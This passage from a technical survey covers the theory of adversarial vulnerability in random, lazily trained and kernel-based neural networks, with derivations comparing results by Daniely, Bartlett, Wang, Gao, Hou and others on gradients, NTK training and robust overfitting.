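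Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, used the gradient again and obtained both the shorter distance and an attack method. They show that the output is bounded, that the gradient's length is at least some constant, and that the gradient changes by at most a third of that constant within the distance an attack needs. A single gradient step of constant length then changes the class with probability at least 0.95. If most entries of the input are not close to zero, the step's length is of order |x|/√(nc), the best possible order.

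Daniely and Mehalel's main tool is a bound on how much a random convolutional layer can stretch a vector. A Fourier transform over the positions splits the layer into separate blocks of at most 2c dimensions, which are small enough for standard results on random matrices. The gradient is then nearly constant because its largest entry tends to zero as the number of positions grows, much as no single neuron matters in a wide two-layer network. The theorem requires constant depth and a twice-differentiable activation with bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. The number of channels must not grow too much from layer to layer, and every layer, including the input, needs at least a constant times log n channels. They conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

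The table compares the theorems. Distances are fractions of |x|, without constants and logarithms.

| Work | Networks covered | What the proof establishes about the gradient | Attack | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, constant depth, sharply shrinking layers | Length has a floor near x | Gradient flow | 1/√d |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer; smooth or ReLU, subexponential width | Nearly constant near x | One step | 1/√d |
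| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, constant depth, related widths | Nearly constant near x | One step | 1/√d |
| Montanari and Wu | General activations, constant depth, no upper limit on width | Predicts f at the end of the step | One step | Slightly above 1/√d |
| Daniely | Convolutional; odd activations at any depth, or ReLU at constant depth | Nothing | None given | 1/√c at worst |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activations, constant depth | Changes by at most a third near x | One step | 1/√d for typical inputs |

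### Very deep networks

The proofs assume constant depth, and the result can fail without it. Bartlett and colleagues also studied random ReLU networks with at least d³ layers of equal and suitably large width. With probability at least 0.9, the relative difference between such a network's outputs at any two inputs of the same length is at most a constant times √(log d/d). In high dimension the network therefore assigns every input to the same class, so it has no adversarial examples.

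The reason is that each random ReLU layer brings different inputs closer together in direction. If two inputs meet at an angle θ, the cosine of the angle after one wide layer is about

(sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π)·cos θ.

The cosine between two perpendicular inputs is 0 at the start, 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.68 after four. After a very large number of layers, all inputs are mapped to nearly the same direction, and the output layer can no longer separate them.

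The first-order margin does not reveal this. The gradient points in a uniformly random direction at any depth, so the margin at a typical input is still about 1, as in a shallow network, even though there is no boundary anywhere. The gradient must therefore turn within a very short distance of x. The function is almost constant, but it has small, rapid fluctuations that determine the gradient. Strong gradients at nearly every input are therefore evidence of vulnerability only if they also stay nearly constant around each input.

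Montanari and Wu describe the same effect in terms of a random function that becomes rougher with depth. They note that Bartlett's example is special because one class takes up the whole space. They call the example's depth exponential in d, but d³ layers are enough. If each class of a deep random network covered a substantial fraction of the sphere, most inputs would still be close to the boundary by isoperimetry, but a single gradient step might no longer reach it. Both papers leave open what happens between constant depth and d³ layers.

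### Labels, data, normalisation and attention

All these theorems compare the outputs at x and x + δ without using correct labels, so they show that random networks are sensitive to small changes, not that they make mistakes. They also don't account for structure in the data. If natural images lie close to a surface with r dimensions, a gradient in a random direction has only about √(r/d) of its length along that surface, so a perturbation along the gradient mostly moves the input away from natural images.

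None of the networks in the table contains normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size. If a network without biases normalises the output of its first layer, multiplying the input by a positive number no longer changes f, and the argument that gave f(x) = ∇f(x)·x now gives ∇f(x)·x = 0. The gradient at each input is then perpendicular to that input, so the angle between them carries no information about the margin.

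The theorems in the table also do not cover attention layers, which combine positions using weights that depend on the input. Daniely's argument could extend to them, since it requires only a random first layer with no preferred direction and a reasonable fraction of rotated inputs in each class. A transformer that begins by applying one random matrix to every image patch meets the first requirement, whatever its later layers do. The second would need a separate proof, and the result would show only that adversarial examples exist, not that the gradient is nearly constant.

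All of these proofs also require the input to be independent of the random weights. The first training step breaks this independence because it makes the weights depend on the training data.

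## Lazy training: networks that stay close to their random start

Very wide networks can fit their training data while each hidden weight vector stays close to its random initial value. Much of what holds for a random network could therefore still hold after training, even though the weights now depend on the data.

### The lazy regime

Most work on this question uses inputs of length 1 and hidden weights of variance 1, as do the formulas below. With this scaling, a random ReLU network with one hidden layer of width k has an input gradient of length about √(d/2), where d is the input dimension. For d = 784, this length is about 20. The decision boundary is typically about 1/√d away from the input.

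Suppose that training changes only the hidden weights, moving each w_ℓ from its random start w_ℓ⁰ to w_ℓ⁰ + v_ℓ. If no v_ℓ is longer than C₀/√k, the output at any input changes by at most

(1/√k) · k · C₀/√k = C₀.

The k changes can add up to a constant, although each vanishes as the network widens. With k = 100,000, d = 784 and C₀ = 10, a weight vector of length 28 moves by at most 0.03, or about 0.1% of its length.

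As long as few neurons switch on or off, the trained network is close to

f₀(x) + (1/√k) · Σ a_ℓ 1[w_ℓ⁰·x > 0] v_ℓ·x,

where f₀ is the function the network computes before training and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This expression is linear in the changes v_ℓ. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when a model behaves like its linearisation around the starting weights. They show that it does not take a wide network: with a suitable scale factor, almost any model trains this way if its output is close to zero at the start.

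Gradient descent on a model that is linear in its weights amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that infinitely wide networks train like this, and named the kernel the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For the hidden layer of a ReLU network and two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, it is

K(x, x') = cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π),

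the inner product of the inputs times the share of neurons that are active at both. Lazy training is often contrasted with feature learning, but St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, find the contrast too simple. In their experiments, the change in any single hidden neuron vanishes with width, but the combined change of the last hidden layer does not.

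The size of C₀ depends on the task. The kernel formula implies that to fit arbitrary ±1 labels on n nearly perpendicular inputs, each weight vector must move by about √(2n)/√k, so C₀ is about √(2n). For 12,665 such inputs, that is about 159. Structured data can need a much smaller C₀. For the same number of handwritten 0s and 1s, a C₀ of 10 is enough.

### Linear in the weights or linear in the input

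Lazy training makes a network nearly linear in its weights, whereas a single-step attack needs the network to be nearly linear in its input. Neither property implies the other. For example, f(x) = c·sin(10,000x) is linear in its one weight c, but its input gradient changes rapidly with x. Conversely, f(x) = w₁w₂x is linear in x but not in its weights. If both weights start at 0.1 and grow to 1, the slope rises from 0.01 to 1, while a linearisation in the weights at the start predicts a slope of only 0.19.

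A proof that lazily trained networks are vulnerable therefore has to show separately that they are nearly linear in the input. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) does this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

### One gradient step after lazy training

Wang and colleagues define the lazy regime as the set of networks whose hidden weight vectors all lie within C₀/√k of their random start, for a constant C₀ that does not depend on k or d. The output weights keep their random values of ±1. They prove a result for a fixed input x of length 1 and a failure probability γ. With probability at least 1 − γ over the random start, for every network in the lazy regime simultaneously, a single step from x along the network's input gradient, of length at most a constant times 1/√d, changes the sign of f. The width must be at least d^2.4 and at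 least a constant times log(1/γ), and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24).

The statement covers all the networks at once, so it holds however training picks one of them. The algorithm may use any data, including x itself, and it may be adversarial training. The theorem only requires x to be independent of the random start, so the trained weights may depend on the data.

The Markov argument used for random networks extends the result from one input to a distribution. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, with probability at least 1 − 10γ, every network in the lazy regime has a robust error of at least 90% against perturbations of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The robust error is the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified. Wang and colleagues also extend the theorem to networks that enter the lazy regime when all their hidden weights are multiplied by the same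 positive number, since this rescaling doesn't change any predicted class.

The proof combines the one-step lemma with bounds on the output, the length of the gradient, and how much the gradient changes nearby.

The output bound follows from the calculation above. The random network's output is of order 1 and training adds at most C₀, so |f(x)| ≤ 2√log(2/γ) + C₀.

For the gradient, write the trained network's gradient at x as ∇f₀(x) + A + B, with

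A = (1/√k) · Σ a_ℓ 1[w_ℓ·x > 0] v_ℓ,

B = (1/√k) · Σ a_ℓ (1[w_ℓ·x > 0] − 1[w_ℓ⁰·x > 0]) w_ℓ⁰.

A comes from the movement of the weights and is at most C₀ long. B comes from neurons that training has switched on or off at x. A neuron can switch only if its initial sum w_ℓ⁰·x is within C₀/√k of zero. Since the sum is a standard Gaussian number, this happens with a probability of about 0.8C₀/√k, so about 0.8C₀√k neurons are borderline. With k = 100,000 and C₀ = 10, that is about 2,500 neurons, or 2.5%. Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the number is at most

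C₀√k + √(k log(1/γ)/2).

If training chose the switching neurons without regard to the rest of their weights, their contributions would largely cancel, and B would have length at most about √(C₀d)/k^(1/4). This bound tends to zero for k ≥ d^2.4. Wang and colleagues bound B this way, but their argument has a gap, because training may switch only the borderline neurons that push the gradient in one particular direction. A union bound over all possible choices closes the gap and adds a term of order C₀. So for large d, the gradient still has length at least √d/4.

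Under the flatness bound, the gradient changes by less than any chosen fraction of √d within a distance of order 1/√d. Wang and colleagues reuse the argument of Bubeck and colleagues for the random part. For the trained part, they again count switching neurons, but for all small steps δ and all permitted weights together. They place a net over the possible steps and show that at most 44·max(1, C₀)·√k neurons can switch between any point of the net and its close neighbours. This bound must hold at every point of a net in about 2d dimensions, which is why √k must exceed d by a logarithmic factor and the theorem requires a width of d^2.4.

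These guarantees are asymptotic. If all unspecified constants are 1, the two limits on the width can both hold only when d exceeds about three million. The bounds are also too loose for an image of ordinary size. With d = 784, C₀ = 10 and γ = 5%, they allow an output as large as 13.8 and a gradient as small as 7, which puts the boundary within a distance of 2, twice the length of the input.

### Experiments on MNIST

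Wang and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on MNIST, using only the digits 0 and 1. They resized the images to between 25 and 784 pixels and trained networks of width 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They stopped training when any weight vector had moved further than C₀/√k, with C₀ set between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1%.

For each test image, they then searched along the input gradient for the shortest perturbation that changed the predicted class. The gradient's length grew roughly like √d, and the perturbation's length relative to the image's shrank like 1/√d. Networks with a larger C₀ needed larger perturbations.

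In a second set of experiments, they used adversarial training, moving the weights back into the permitted range after every update, and attacked the trained networks with PGD. With k = 1,000 and C₀ = 10, the networks withstood perturbations shorter than about 5/√d, but their accuracy fell to zero for slightly longer ones. For full-size images, this threshold is 0.18, or 18% of the input's length. That is much larger than the perturbations that fool networks on photographs, but the threshold scales with d as the theorem predicts.

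Wang and colleagues also kept the perturbation at 0.2 and the image size at 784 pixels, and varied the limit on how far the weights could move. When this limit was below about 25/√k, robust accuracy quickly dropped to zero. Just above that value, adversarial training produced networks that resisted the attack completely. They conclude that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime.

But the weights had not moved far in the robust networks either. For k = 1,000, a distance of 25/√k is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's length. The paper's definition of lazy training allows any constant C₀, so C₀ = 25 counts as lazy just as C₀ = 10 does. The experiment shows that C₀ matters a great deal at this dimension, and the sizes of A, B and ∇f₀ may explain why.

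### Does the vulnerability come from the random start?

The theorem's proof gives the random start and training very different roles. The start contributes a gradient of length about √(d/2), while training contributes A + B, which is of order C₀. For a fixed C₀ and large d, almost the entire gradient is left over from before training. This raises the question of what happens if one removes the initial function and classifies with the learned part alone,

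h(x) = f(x) − f₀(x).

Wang and colleagues' paper does not include the following derivation. At a single input, the gradient of h is A + B, so its length is of order C₀ and does not grow with d. The value of h can also be of order C₀, so its first-order margin can be of order 1, comparable to the length of the input, whereas the margin of f is at most of order C₀/√d.

A first-order margin at one point proves nothing about the distance to the boundary, but in one example that distance can be computed exactly. Take a vector u of length 1 and let training move every weight vector by

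v_ℓ = (C₀/√k) a_ℓ u,

which keeps the network in the lazy regime. About half the neurons are active at any input, so h(x) is close to (C₀/2) u·x. The sign of h is even exactly that of u·x. If u·x is positive, neurons with a_ℓ = +1 receive a larger sum than before and neurons with a_ℓ = −1 a smaller one. ReLU never decreases, so no neuron's contribution to h is negative, and those of the neurons that were already active are positive. If u·x is negative, all the signs reverse. In a network this wide, some neurons are active at every input, so the decision boundary of h is the hyperplane u·x = 0.

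Suppose that u·x is 0.5 for every input in one class and −0.5 for every input in the other. Then h classifies every input correctly, and the closest adversarial example is 0.5 away, half the length of the input, for any d. Adding f₀ back leaves the output at about C₀/4 but raises the gradient's length to about √(d/2 + C₀²/4). With C₀ = 10, the first-order margin drops to about 0.12 for d = 784 and 0.009 for images of ImageNet size.

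Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, cancel the initial function without subtracting it. They start the hidden neurons in pairs with identical hidden weights and opposite output weights, so f₀ is zero everywhere. They do this to avoid technical complications, but it also removes the gradient that the vulnerability theorem depends on. With paired weights, f equals h, and the choice of v_ℓ above gives the trained network itself the boundary u·x = 0. The conclusion that every lazily trained network is vulnerable is therefore false for paired starts.

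The example uses weights chosen by hand. Gradient descent from a paired start begins in a similar direction, since its first step moves each w_ℓ along a_ℓ times a label-weighted average of the training inputs. But a general guarantee for trained networks would need a bound on ∇h throughout a ball around x, not only at x. The bound on A holds everywhere. For B, different neurons are borderline at different points, so a proof has to control their combined effect across the whole ball at once, for weights that training may have matched to the random start. The proof would also have to show that h(x) is large enough compared with C₀.

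The comparison of gradients could also explain the threshold of 25/√k. If the gradient has length 20, the output must be at least about 4 to withstand a perturbation of 0.2. Since only half the neurons are active, the learned part can supply at most about C₀/2, so C₀ must be at least about 7 or 8 even under ideal conditions. At C₀ = 25, which is close to √784 = 28, training can change the gradient by an amount comparable to the contribution of the initial weights. This explanation is untested because all the networks in these experiments started from independent weights. Repeating the experiments with paired weights would test it directly.

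Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, support the same view in a regression problem with unlimited data and a quadratic target function. They measure robustness by the average squared length of the input gradient, and compare linearised networks with and without the initial function. They find that lazily trained networks can keep the poor robustness of their random start if the scale of the initial weights is unsuitable. A small average gradient is weaker evidence of robustness than a certified distance, but this result concerns weights that minimise the error, unlike the hand-picked example.

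### One direction shared by all inputs

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, found another effect of the random start. They computed one-step perturbations for many inputs, gave each perturbation the label of its input, and tested whether a linear classifier could separate the two classes.

For a random ReLU network with one hidden layer, they prove that it can. Let W be the matrix of hidden weights and a the vector of output weights. The separating vector is −Wᵀa, and the probability that it misclassifies any of the n perturbations is at most n times a quantity that shrinks exponentially in d and k. The vector Wᵀa is the sum of a_ℓw_ℓ over all neurons. Up to scaling, it is the same direction as the earlier universal perturbation for random ReLU networks. Its inner product with the input gradient is close to 1/2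 when the weights have the usual scale. If we simplify by treating the active neurons as an independent random half, this inner product has a standard deviation of about √(1/d + 5/(4k)). For d = 784 and k = 10,000 this is 0.037, so a negative value would be more than 13 standard deviations below the mean.

Linear separability is a weaker property than universal vulnerability because it requires only that every gradient have a positive component, however small, along a common direction. It holds trivially for a linear classifier, since every perturbation points along the weight vector w or against it.

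The theorem also covers trained networks in the NTK regime, where the separating vector is still −Wᵀa, computed from the weights before training. Someone who knew only these initial weights could therefore tell which class a perturbation was made for. This fits the derivation above. If the initial weights are paired, Wᵀa is exactly zero and the argument no longer works. The proof again concerns extreme widths, because it bounds one error term by 1/log k and needs the total error to stay below 1/32, which would take a width k of more than 10^13.

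Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001 to imitate the lazy regime. A linear model could fit the one-step perturbations perfectly at every stage of training, and it also classified perturbations of test images well. The network itself reached 100% accuracy on its training images, which no linear model could fit. They do not report how far the weights moved, so the small learning rate is only a stand-in for laziness.

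With a learning rate of 0.1, the perturbations became harder to separate, though a linear model still classified them better than it classified the images. Part of the decline occurred because the error signal at the output, which the attack uses to compute its gradient, carries less information about the label as the training loss falls. This part is unrelated to the input gradient's flatness. Raising the softmax temperature when computing the perturbations made them somewhat easier to separate again.

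### Does a robust network exist near the start?

Gao and colleagues had concluded that adversarial training near the random start finds a robust network, which seems to be the opposite of what Wang and colleagues concluded.

For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, gradient descent on attacked inputs provably reaches a loss within ε of the best robust loss of any network whose weights lie within a total distance R of the start. The width must be at least of order R⁴/ε². The attack can be any rule for perturbing inputs, but the guarantee covers only the attack used in training. The proof treats the attacker as an opponent who picks a new loss function at every step. Since the network is almost linear in its weights, standard results for such games with convex losses apply approximately. A similar result holds for deep ReLU networks, but the algorithm has to move the weights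 back towards the start whenever they stray too far.

The other part concerns whether a network with low robust loss exists near the start, because coming close to the best robust loss is of little use if even the best is poor. Gao and colleagues assume that some function built from the NTK fits the label of every training input across its set of permitted perturbations. They show that a wide enough network near the start can approximate this function. They note that the assumption holds for many activations whose kernels can approximate any continuous function, but that the necessary R can grow exponentially with d.

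Wang and colleagues reply that their theorem rules out robust networks in the lazy regime, so the assumption may be wrong. They mention that Gao and colleagues tie the output weights together in pairs, but list this among the differences that may not matter. The derivation above shows that it is essential, because pairing removes the initial gradient. The theorems also differ in the radius. A total distance of R spread over k neurons is R/√k for each, so R corresponds to C₀. Wang and colleagues keep C₀ fixed as d grows, whereas Gao and colleagues let R be as large as the data require, so both theorems can be true.

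Wang and colleagues also object that Gao and colleagues bound the robust error only on the training data. This is a limitation, but it does not explain the disagreement, because the vulnerability theorem applies to any input that is independent of the random start, including the training inputs.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, replaced the assumption with a proof for ReLU networks. The proof requires well-separated training inputs. If every two are at least δ apart and the attacker can move each by at most ρ, then δ(δ − 2ρ) must be at least some γ > 0. They build a polynomial that is close to 1 when two inputs are within ρ of each other and close to 0 when they are at least δ − ρ apart. Summing one copy per training input, weighted by its label, gives a function that fits all the labels robustly. A network near its random start can approximate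 this function, and adversarial training then reaches a robust training loss of at most ε. For a fixed γ, the required width is polynomial in d, n and 1/ε, but the exponent grows like 1/γ.

The approximation has to hold at every input at once, because an attacker can look for the one place where it fails. Earlier proofs showed that a wide network is close to its linearisation at any given input, but their failure probability was too large for a union bound over a net of inputs unless the width was exponential in d. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues reduce this probability to exp(−Ω(k^(1/3))), where Ω hides a constant factor, so polynomial width is enough. Their bound covers the network's values but not its gradients, and this is enough for robustness.

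Their random start is also much smaller. The output weights are ±k^(−1/3) and the hidden weights have variance 1/k, so the initial function tends to zero as the network widens. Apart from the bias terms, rescaling the weights turns this into the network that Wang and colleagues study, with each weight vector allowed to move up to Rk^(1/3)/√k. In those units, C₀ is Rk^(1/3), which grows with the width. Shrinking the initial function therefore has the same effect on the predicted classes as letting the weights move further.

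| Work | Function before training | Movement of a weight vector, in the same units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Random, with a gradient of about √(d/2) | C₀/√k, with C₀ fixed as d grows | Every network is vulnerable at most inputs |
| Gao and colleagues, one hidden layer | Zero everywhere | About R/√k, with R depending on the data | Adversarial training fits the training data robustly if the kernel can |
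| Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues | Tends to zero with width | Rk^(1/3)/√k | Adversarial training fits well-separated training data robustly |

The positive results in the table cover only training data. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) extends them to new inputs. The paper covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and general data distributions, and uses early stopping to keep the weights near their starting values. With suitable parameters, adversarial training brings the robust test loss arbitrarily close to the lowest value any classifier could achieve. Getting a nearly optimal misclassification rate from this also requires a well-chosen classification threshold.

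The result assumes that training always finds the worst permitted perturbation, which is not feasible in practice. Even the optimum may be poor if the classes lie close together. The bound on the gap between training and test loss grows with how far the weights move and shrinks like 1/√n with n training examples, so a classifier whose weights must move further needs more data to keep the same bound. Like the theorems of Gao and colleagues and of Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, the result does not hold C₀ fixed while the dimension grows.

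## Kernel and random-features models: when smoothness brings robustness

In the lazy regime, an infinitely wide network learns by kernel regression, which has an explicit solution. Researchers can therefore calculate how robust a particular trained network is, instead of proving a bound for every network near the random initialization.

### Kernel regression and training time

Let X stand for n training inputs with numerical labels y. K(X, X) is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. If the network is zero everywhere before training, gradient flow on the squared error produces, at time t, the function

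f_t(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−tK(X,X)/n)) y.

Each eigenvector of K(X, X) is a pattern of labels across the training inputs. By time t, the network has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−tλ/n) of the pattern with eigenvalue λ. Smooth patterns have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them early. Patterns in which nearby inputs have very different labels come last.

As t grows, f_t approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, which is the function with the smallest kernel norm among those that match every training label exactly. For the NTK, a function's norm is the smallest total distance the weights can move to produce it.

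### Early stopping

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study inputs in the cube [0, 1]^d whose labels equal a target function f* plus noise. They define the adversarial risk of a trained function f̂ as the average, over training sets and test inputs X, of

max (f̂(x') − f*(X))² over all x' with |x' − X| ≤ r.

With r = 0 this is the ordinary squared error. The target has Sobolev smoothness s, which for a whole number s means that its derivatives up to order s have a finite mean square. Hou and colleagues prove that the best worst-case risk any method can achieve is, up to constants,

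r^(2·min(1,s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The second term is the usual error from learning with n noisy labels. The first remains even if f* is known exactly, because a target with slope 1 changes by r over a distance r. Smoothness beyond s = 1 does not reduce this term, since a very smooth function can still be steep.

A wide ReLU network attains this rate by ordinary training if s > d/2 and training stops at t = n^((d+1)/(2s+d)). For d = 5 and s = 3, the risk is of order r² + n^(−6/11). With 10,000 training inputs and all constants set to 1, the second term is 0.0066, so attacks shorter than about 0.08 add less than that to the risk. The stopping time doesn't depend on r, and training uses no attacked inputs.

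The proof works because the Sobolev norm of f̂ at the stopping time stays bounded on average, however large n is. This bound limits the average squared slope and, because s exceeds d/2, also rules out tall, narrow spikes, which can have very little average squared slope in two or more dimensions. This kind of smoothness limits the length of the gradient, whereas local flatness limits only how much the gradient changes.

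### What happens when the network fits the noise

If training continues until the network fits every label, the adversarial risk can grow without limit. Hou and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, it is at least a constant times log(nr^d) whenever nr^d tends to infinity. Under this condition, the number of training inputs within the attacker's reach keeps growing.

An attacker with N training inputs within reach can move to the one with the most extreme label, where f̂ equals that label. For noise with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the largest and smallest of N noise values is about 5σ for N = 100 and 6.5σ for N = 1,000. The square of this gap grows like log N. The argument applies to every interpolant, not just the one the NTK selects.

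Fitting noise also makes the function steep. If two training inputs are a distance h apart and their labels differ by Δ, a function that fits both labels must have a slope of at least Δ/h somewhere between them. With 1,000 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, the target sin(2πx) and noise with σ = 0.3, the noise at neighbouring inputs differs by about 0.34 on average. The interpolant must therefore have slopes of about 340, while the target's slope never exceeds 6.3.

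This problem can occur even when the ordinary test error is low. Hou and colleagues consider a kernel with an added term that is sharply peaked at distance zero. Its interpolant follows a smooth target almost everywhere and fits each noisy label with a very narrow spike. Random test inputs rarely land on a spike, so the ordinary error tends to zero. But an attacker can move an input onto one, so the adversarial risk still diverges.

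The lower bound on the risk already holds at finite times, once t exceeds n^(1+6/d). For n = 1,000, d = 5 and s = 3, this threshold is about 4 million, while the optimal stopping time is about 43 up to constants. The theorems do not show when robustness disappears between these times.

In experiments with the exact NTK formula, the adversarial risk fell and then rose on all three data sets. The rise was sharp for a one-dimensional sine function, but the risk levelled off for a five-dimensional version and for medical data with ten input variables. This fits the condition on nr^d. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 fills so little of the unit cube that it takes about four billion evenly spread training inputs for a typical ball to contain one. Hou and colleagues do not resolve the case where the dimension grows.

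### Prolonged adversarial training

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, derive a similar formula for adversarial training. Their attacker moves each training input uphill on the loss by gradient flow for a fixed time S, with a learning rate η_i(t) that controls the strength of the attack. For squared error and infinite width, the average trained function has the same form as before, but each training input has its own clock, which at time t reads

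∫₀ᵗ exp(g_i² η_i(τ) S) dτ,

where g_i is the length of the untrained network's gradient at that input. The attack multiplies the error at the input by the exponential factor, and the network corrects larger errors faster.

As long as the effective training times are finite and unequal, the adversarially trained network differs from an ordinarily trained one. If the perturbations are small enough and training continues, the network eventually fits every pattern and converges to the same interpolant as it would without attacks. Fu and Wang propose that this explains robust overfitting, the loss of robustness that occurs when adversarial training runs too long.

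The way Fu and Wang model the attacker limits this explanation. Once the network fits a label exactly, the squared error has zero gradient at that input, so the modelled attack does not move it. An attacker with a fixed radius could still raise the loss. Fu and Wang also compute the attack from the gradient of the untrained network. With paired initial weights, this gradient is zero, so their formula makes adversarial training identical to ordinary training.

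Their experiments give more direct evidence that interpolation is harmful. They trained on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 4/255. An infinitely wide network with five fully connected layers, trained to interpolation, had 16% accuracy under attack. When they instead chose the clock readings directly, using attacked versions of 2,000 of the images for validation, accuracy rose to 29%, matching an adversarially trained finite-width network. For convolutional networks of the same depth, accuracy was 8% at interpolation, 30% with chosen clock readings and 20% for the finite-width network. The kernel can therefore represent considerably more robust functions than the one ordinary training eventually reaches.

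### Noisy labels in high dimension

Fitting noise can still make a kernel model steep when training inputs are far apart. For n perpendicular inputs x_i of length 1 with random labels y_i = ±1, the shortest weight vector w that satisfies w·x_i = y_i for every i is the sum of the vectors y_i x_i, which has length √n.

Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, extends this to networks with one hidden layer and inputs on the unit sphere. The results cover functions of the form Σ c_i K(x_i, x) whose training error is well below the level that the noise sets for new data. Their root-mean-square gradient is at least of order √n, up to logarithms, in these cases:

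- infinitely wide random-features and NTK models, if d is larger than n; and
- random-features networks of finite width k, if k is proportional to d.

The minimum-norm interpolant attains this floor. For finite-width NTK models with k proportional to d, Dohmatob proves a lower floor of √(n/k).

Networks that can turn their hidden weights towards single training inputs avoid this cost. For the same n perpendicular inputs, let

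f(x) = Σ 2y_i max(0, x_i·x − ½).

This function equals y_i at x_i. At any input x of length 1, the squares of the x_i·x add up to at most 1, so at most three neurons are active and the gradient has length at most 2√3 ≈ 3.5. With n = 10,000, the linear interpolant has a gradient of length 100.

The number of neurons still matters. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020), Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that any network with m hidden neurons that fits n noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m). *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves this for ReLU networks up to a logarithmic factor, with no limit on the size of the weights. Shmalo also constructs interpolants with 2n neurons and a bounded Lipschitz constant for well-separated data in high dimension.

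The Lipschitz constant may reflect only a few very steep places, so Dohmatob instead gives a lower bound on the average squared gradient norm. But a few steep places can dominate this average too, so the bound does not establish the strong-gradient condition, which must hold for most inputs.

### Output weights that cancel the gradient

Without noise to fit, a random-features network may have no useful lower bound on the size of its gradient. Dohmatob and colleagues include networks of this type among the locally flat classifiers, but the theorems they cite for random networks assume random output weights and do not carry over to arbitrary ones. If all but one of the output weights are zero, for example, the network is a single ReLU neuron, whose gradient jumps from zero to its full length at the kink.

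Strong gradients can fail even when the network is nearly flat. Take inputs of length 1, hidden weights w_ℓ of variance 1 and a fixed vector u of length 1, and set each output weight in proportion to u·w_ℓ:

f(x) = (2/k) · Σ (u·w_ℓ) max(0, w_ℓ·x).

The average of f(x) over the random hidden weights is exactly u·x, whose gradient is u. For d inputs and a finite number k of neurons, the mean squared length of the gradient of f is about 1 + 2d/k. The 2d/k term comes from random contributions that have not cancelled. It is 20 if there are ten times as many inputs as neurons, but only 0.02 if there are a hundred times as many neurons as inputs.

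Suppose u·x is 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other. With k = 100d, the first-order margin is then about 0.5, half the length of the input. With random output weights, it would be about 1/√d. The wide network's gradient hardly changes between inputs, so flatness makes the classifier robust here.

In the random-features experiment of Dohmatob and colleagues, the network had 100 neurons and 784 inputs, so this cancellation could not occur. A random 784 × 100 matrix with columns of length about 1 has a smallest singular value of about 0.64. The gradient at any input is therefore at least 0.64 times as long as the vector of the active neurons' output weights. For wider networks, a floor needs its own proof. Dohmatob and Bietti give a suitable starting point. For standard Gaussian inputs and output weights z, the average squared gradient is zᵀCz, where

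C_jℓ = (w_j·w_ℓ) · E[ψ'(w_j·x) ψ'(w_ℓ·x)].

The smallest eigenvalue of C determines how short the gradient can be, on average, for output weights of a given norm. A proof of vulnerability would also have to compare this length with the size of the output.

### Training regimes compared

Dohmatob and Bietti use this formula to compare several kinds of training on their quadratic target, xᵀBx minus its mean. They divide the test error by the error of always predicting zero, and the model's average squared gradient by the target's. Γ is the covariance of the random hidden weights, S_m is the sum of B's m largest squared eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them, and |·| is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

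| Network of width m | Test error | Average squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, quadratic activation | 1 + q, with q = (1 + \|Γ\|²)/\|B\|² | q |
| Fully trained, quadratic activation | 1 − S_m | S_m |
| Random features, m much larger than d | 1 − α², with α = tr(BΓ)/(\|B\|\|Γ\|) | α² |
| Linearised in the hidden weights, B proportional to the identity, m ≤ d | 1 − m/d | m/d |

Suppose B gives half of the coordinates equal weight and the rest zero weight, while the hidden weights are spread evenly over all directions. Then α² = ½, so even a very wide random-features network learns only half of the target. A fully trained network learns all of it with d/2 neurons.

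In every trained row the two columns add up to 1, which Dohmatob and Bietti describe as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The sum follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because a least-squares fit splits the target into a learned part and a perpendicular remainder, whose average squared values add up to the target's. For a quadratic function with mean zero, the average squared gradient is always twice the average squared value, so a network that has learned half of the target has half of the target's squared gradient. A network that always outputs zero counts as perfectly robust, and the trade-off does not mean that accurate networks are steeper than the target.

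The same identity shows that some of the formulas for linearised training need correcting. If the target depends on a single direction and m = d/2, the test error is 0.25, so the gradient measure must be 0.75, but Dohmatob and Bietti's formula gives 0.375.

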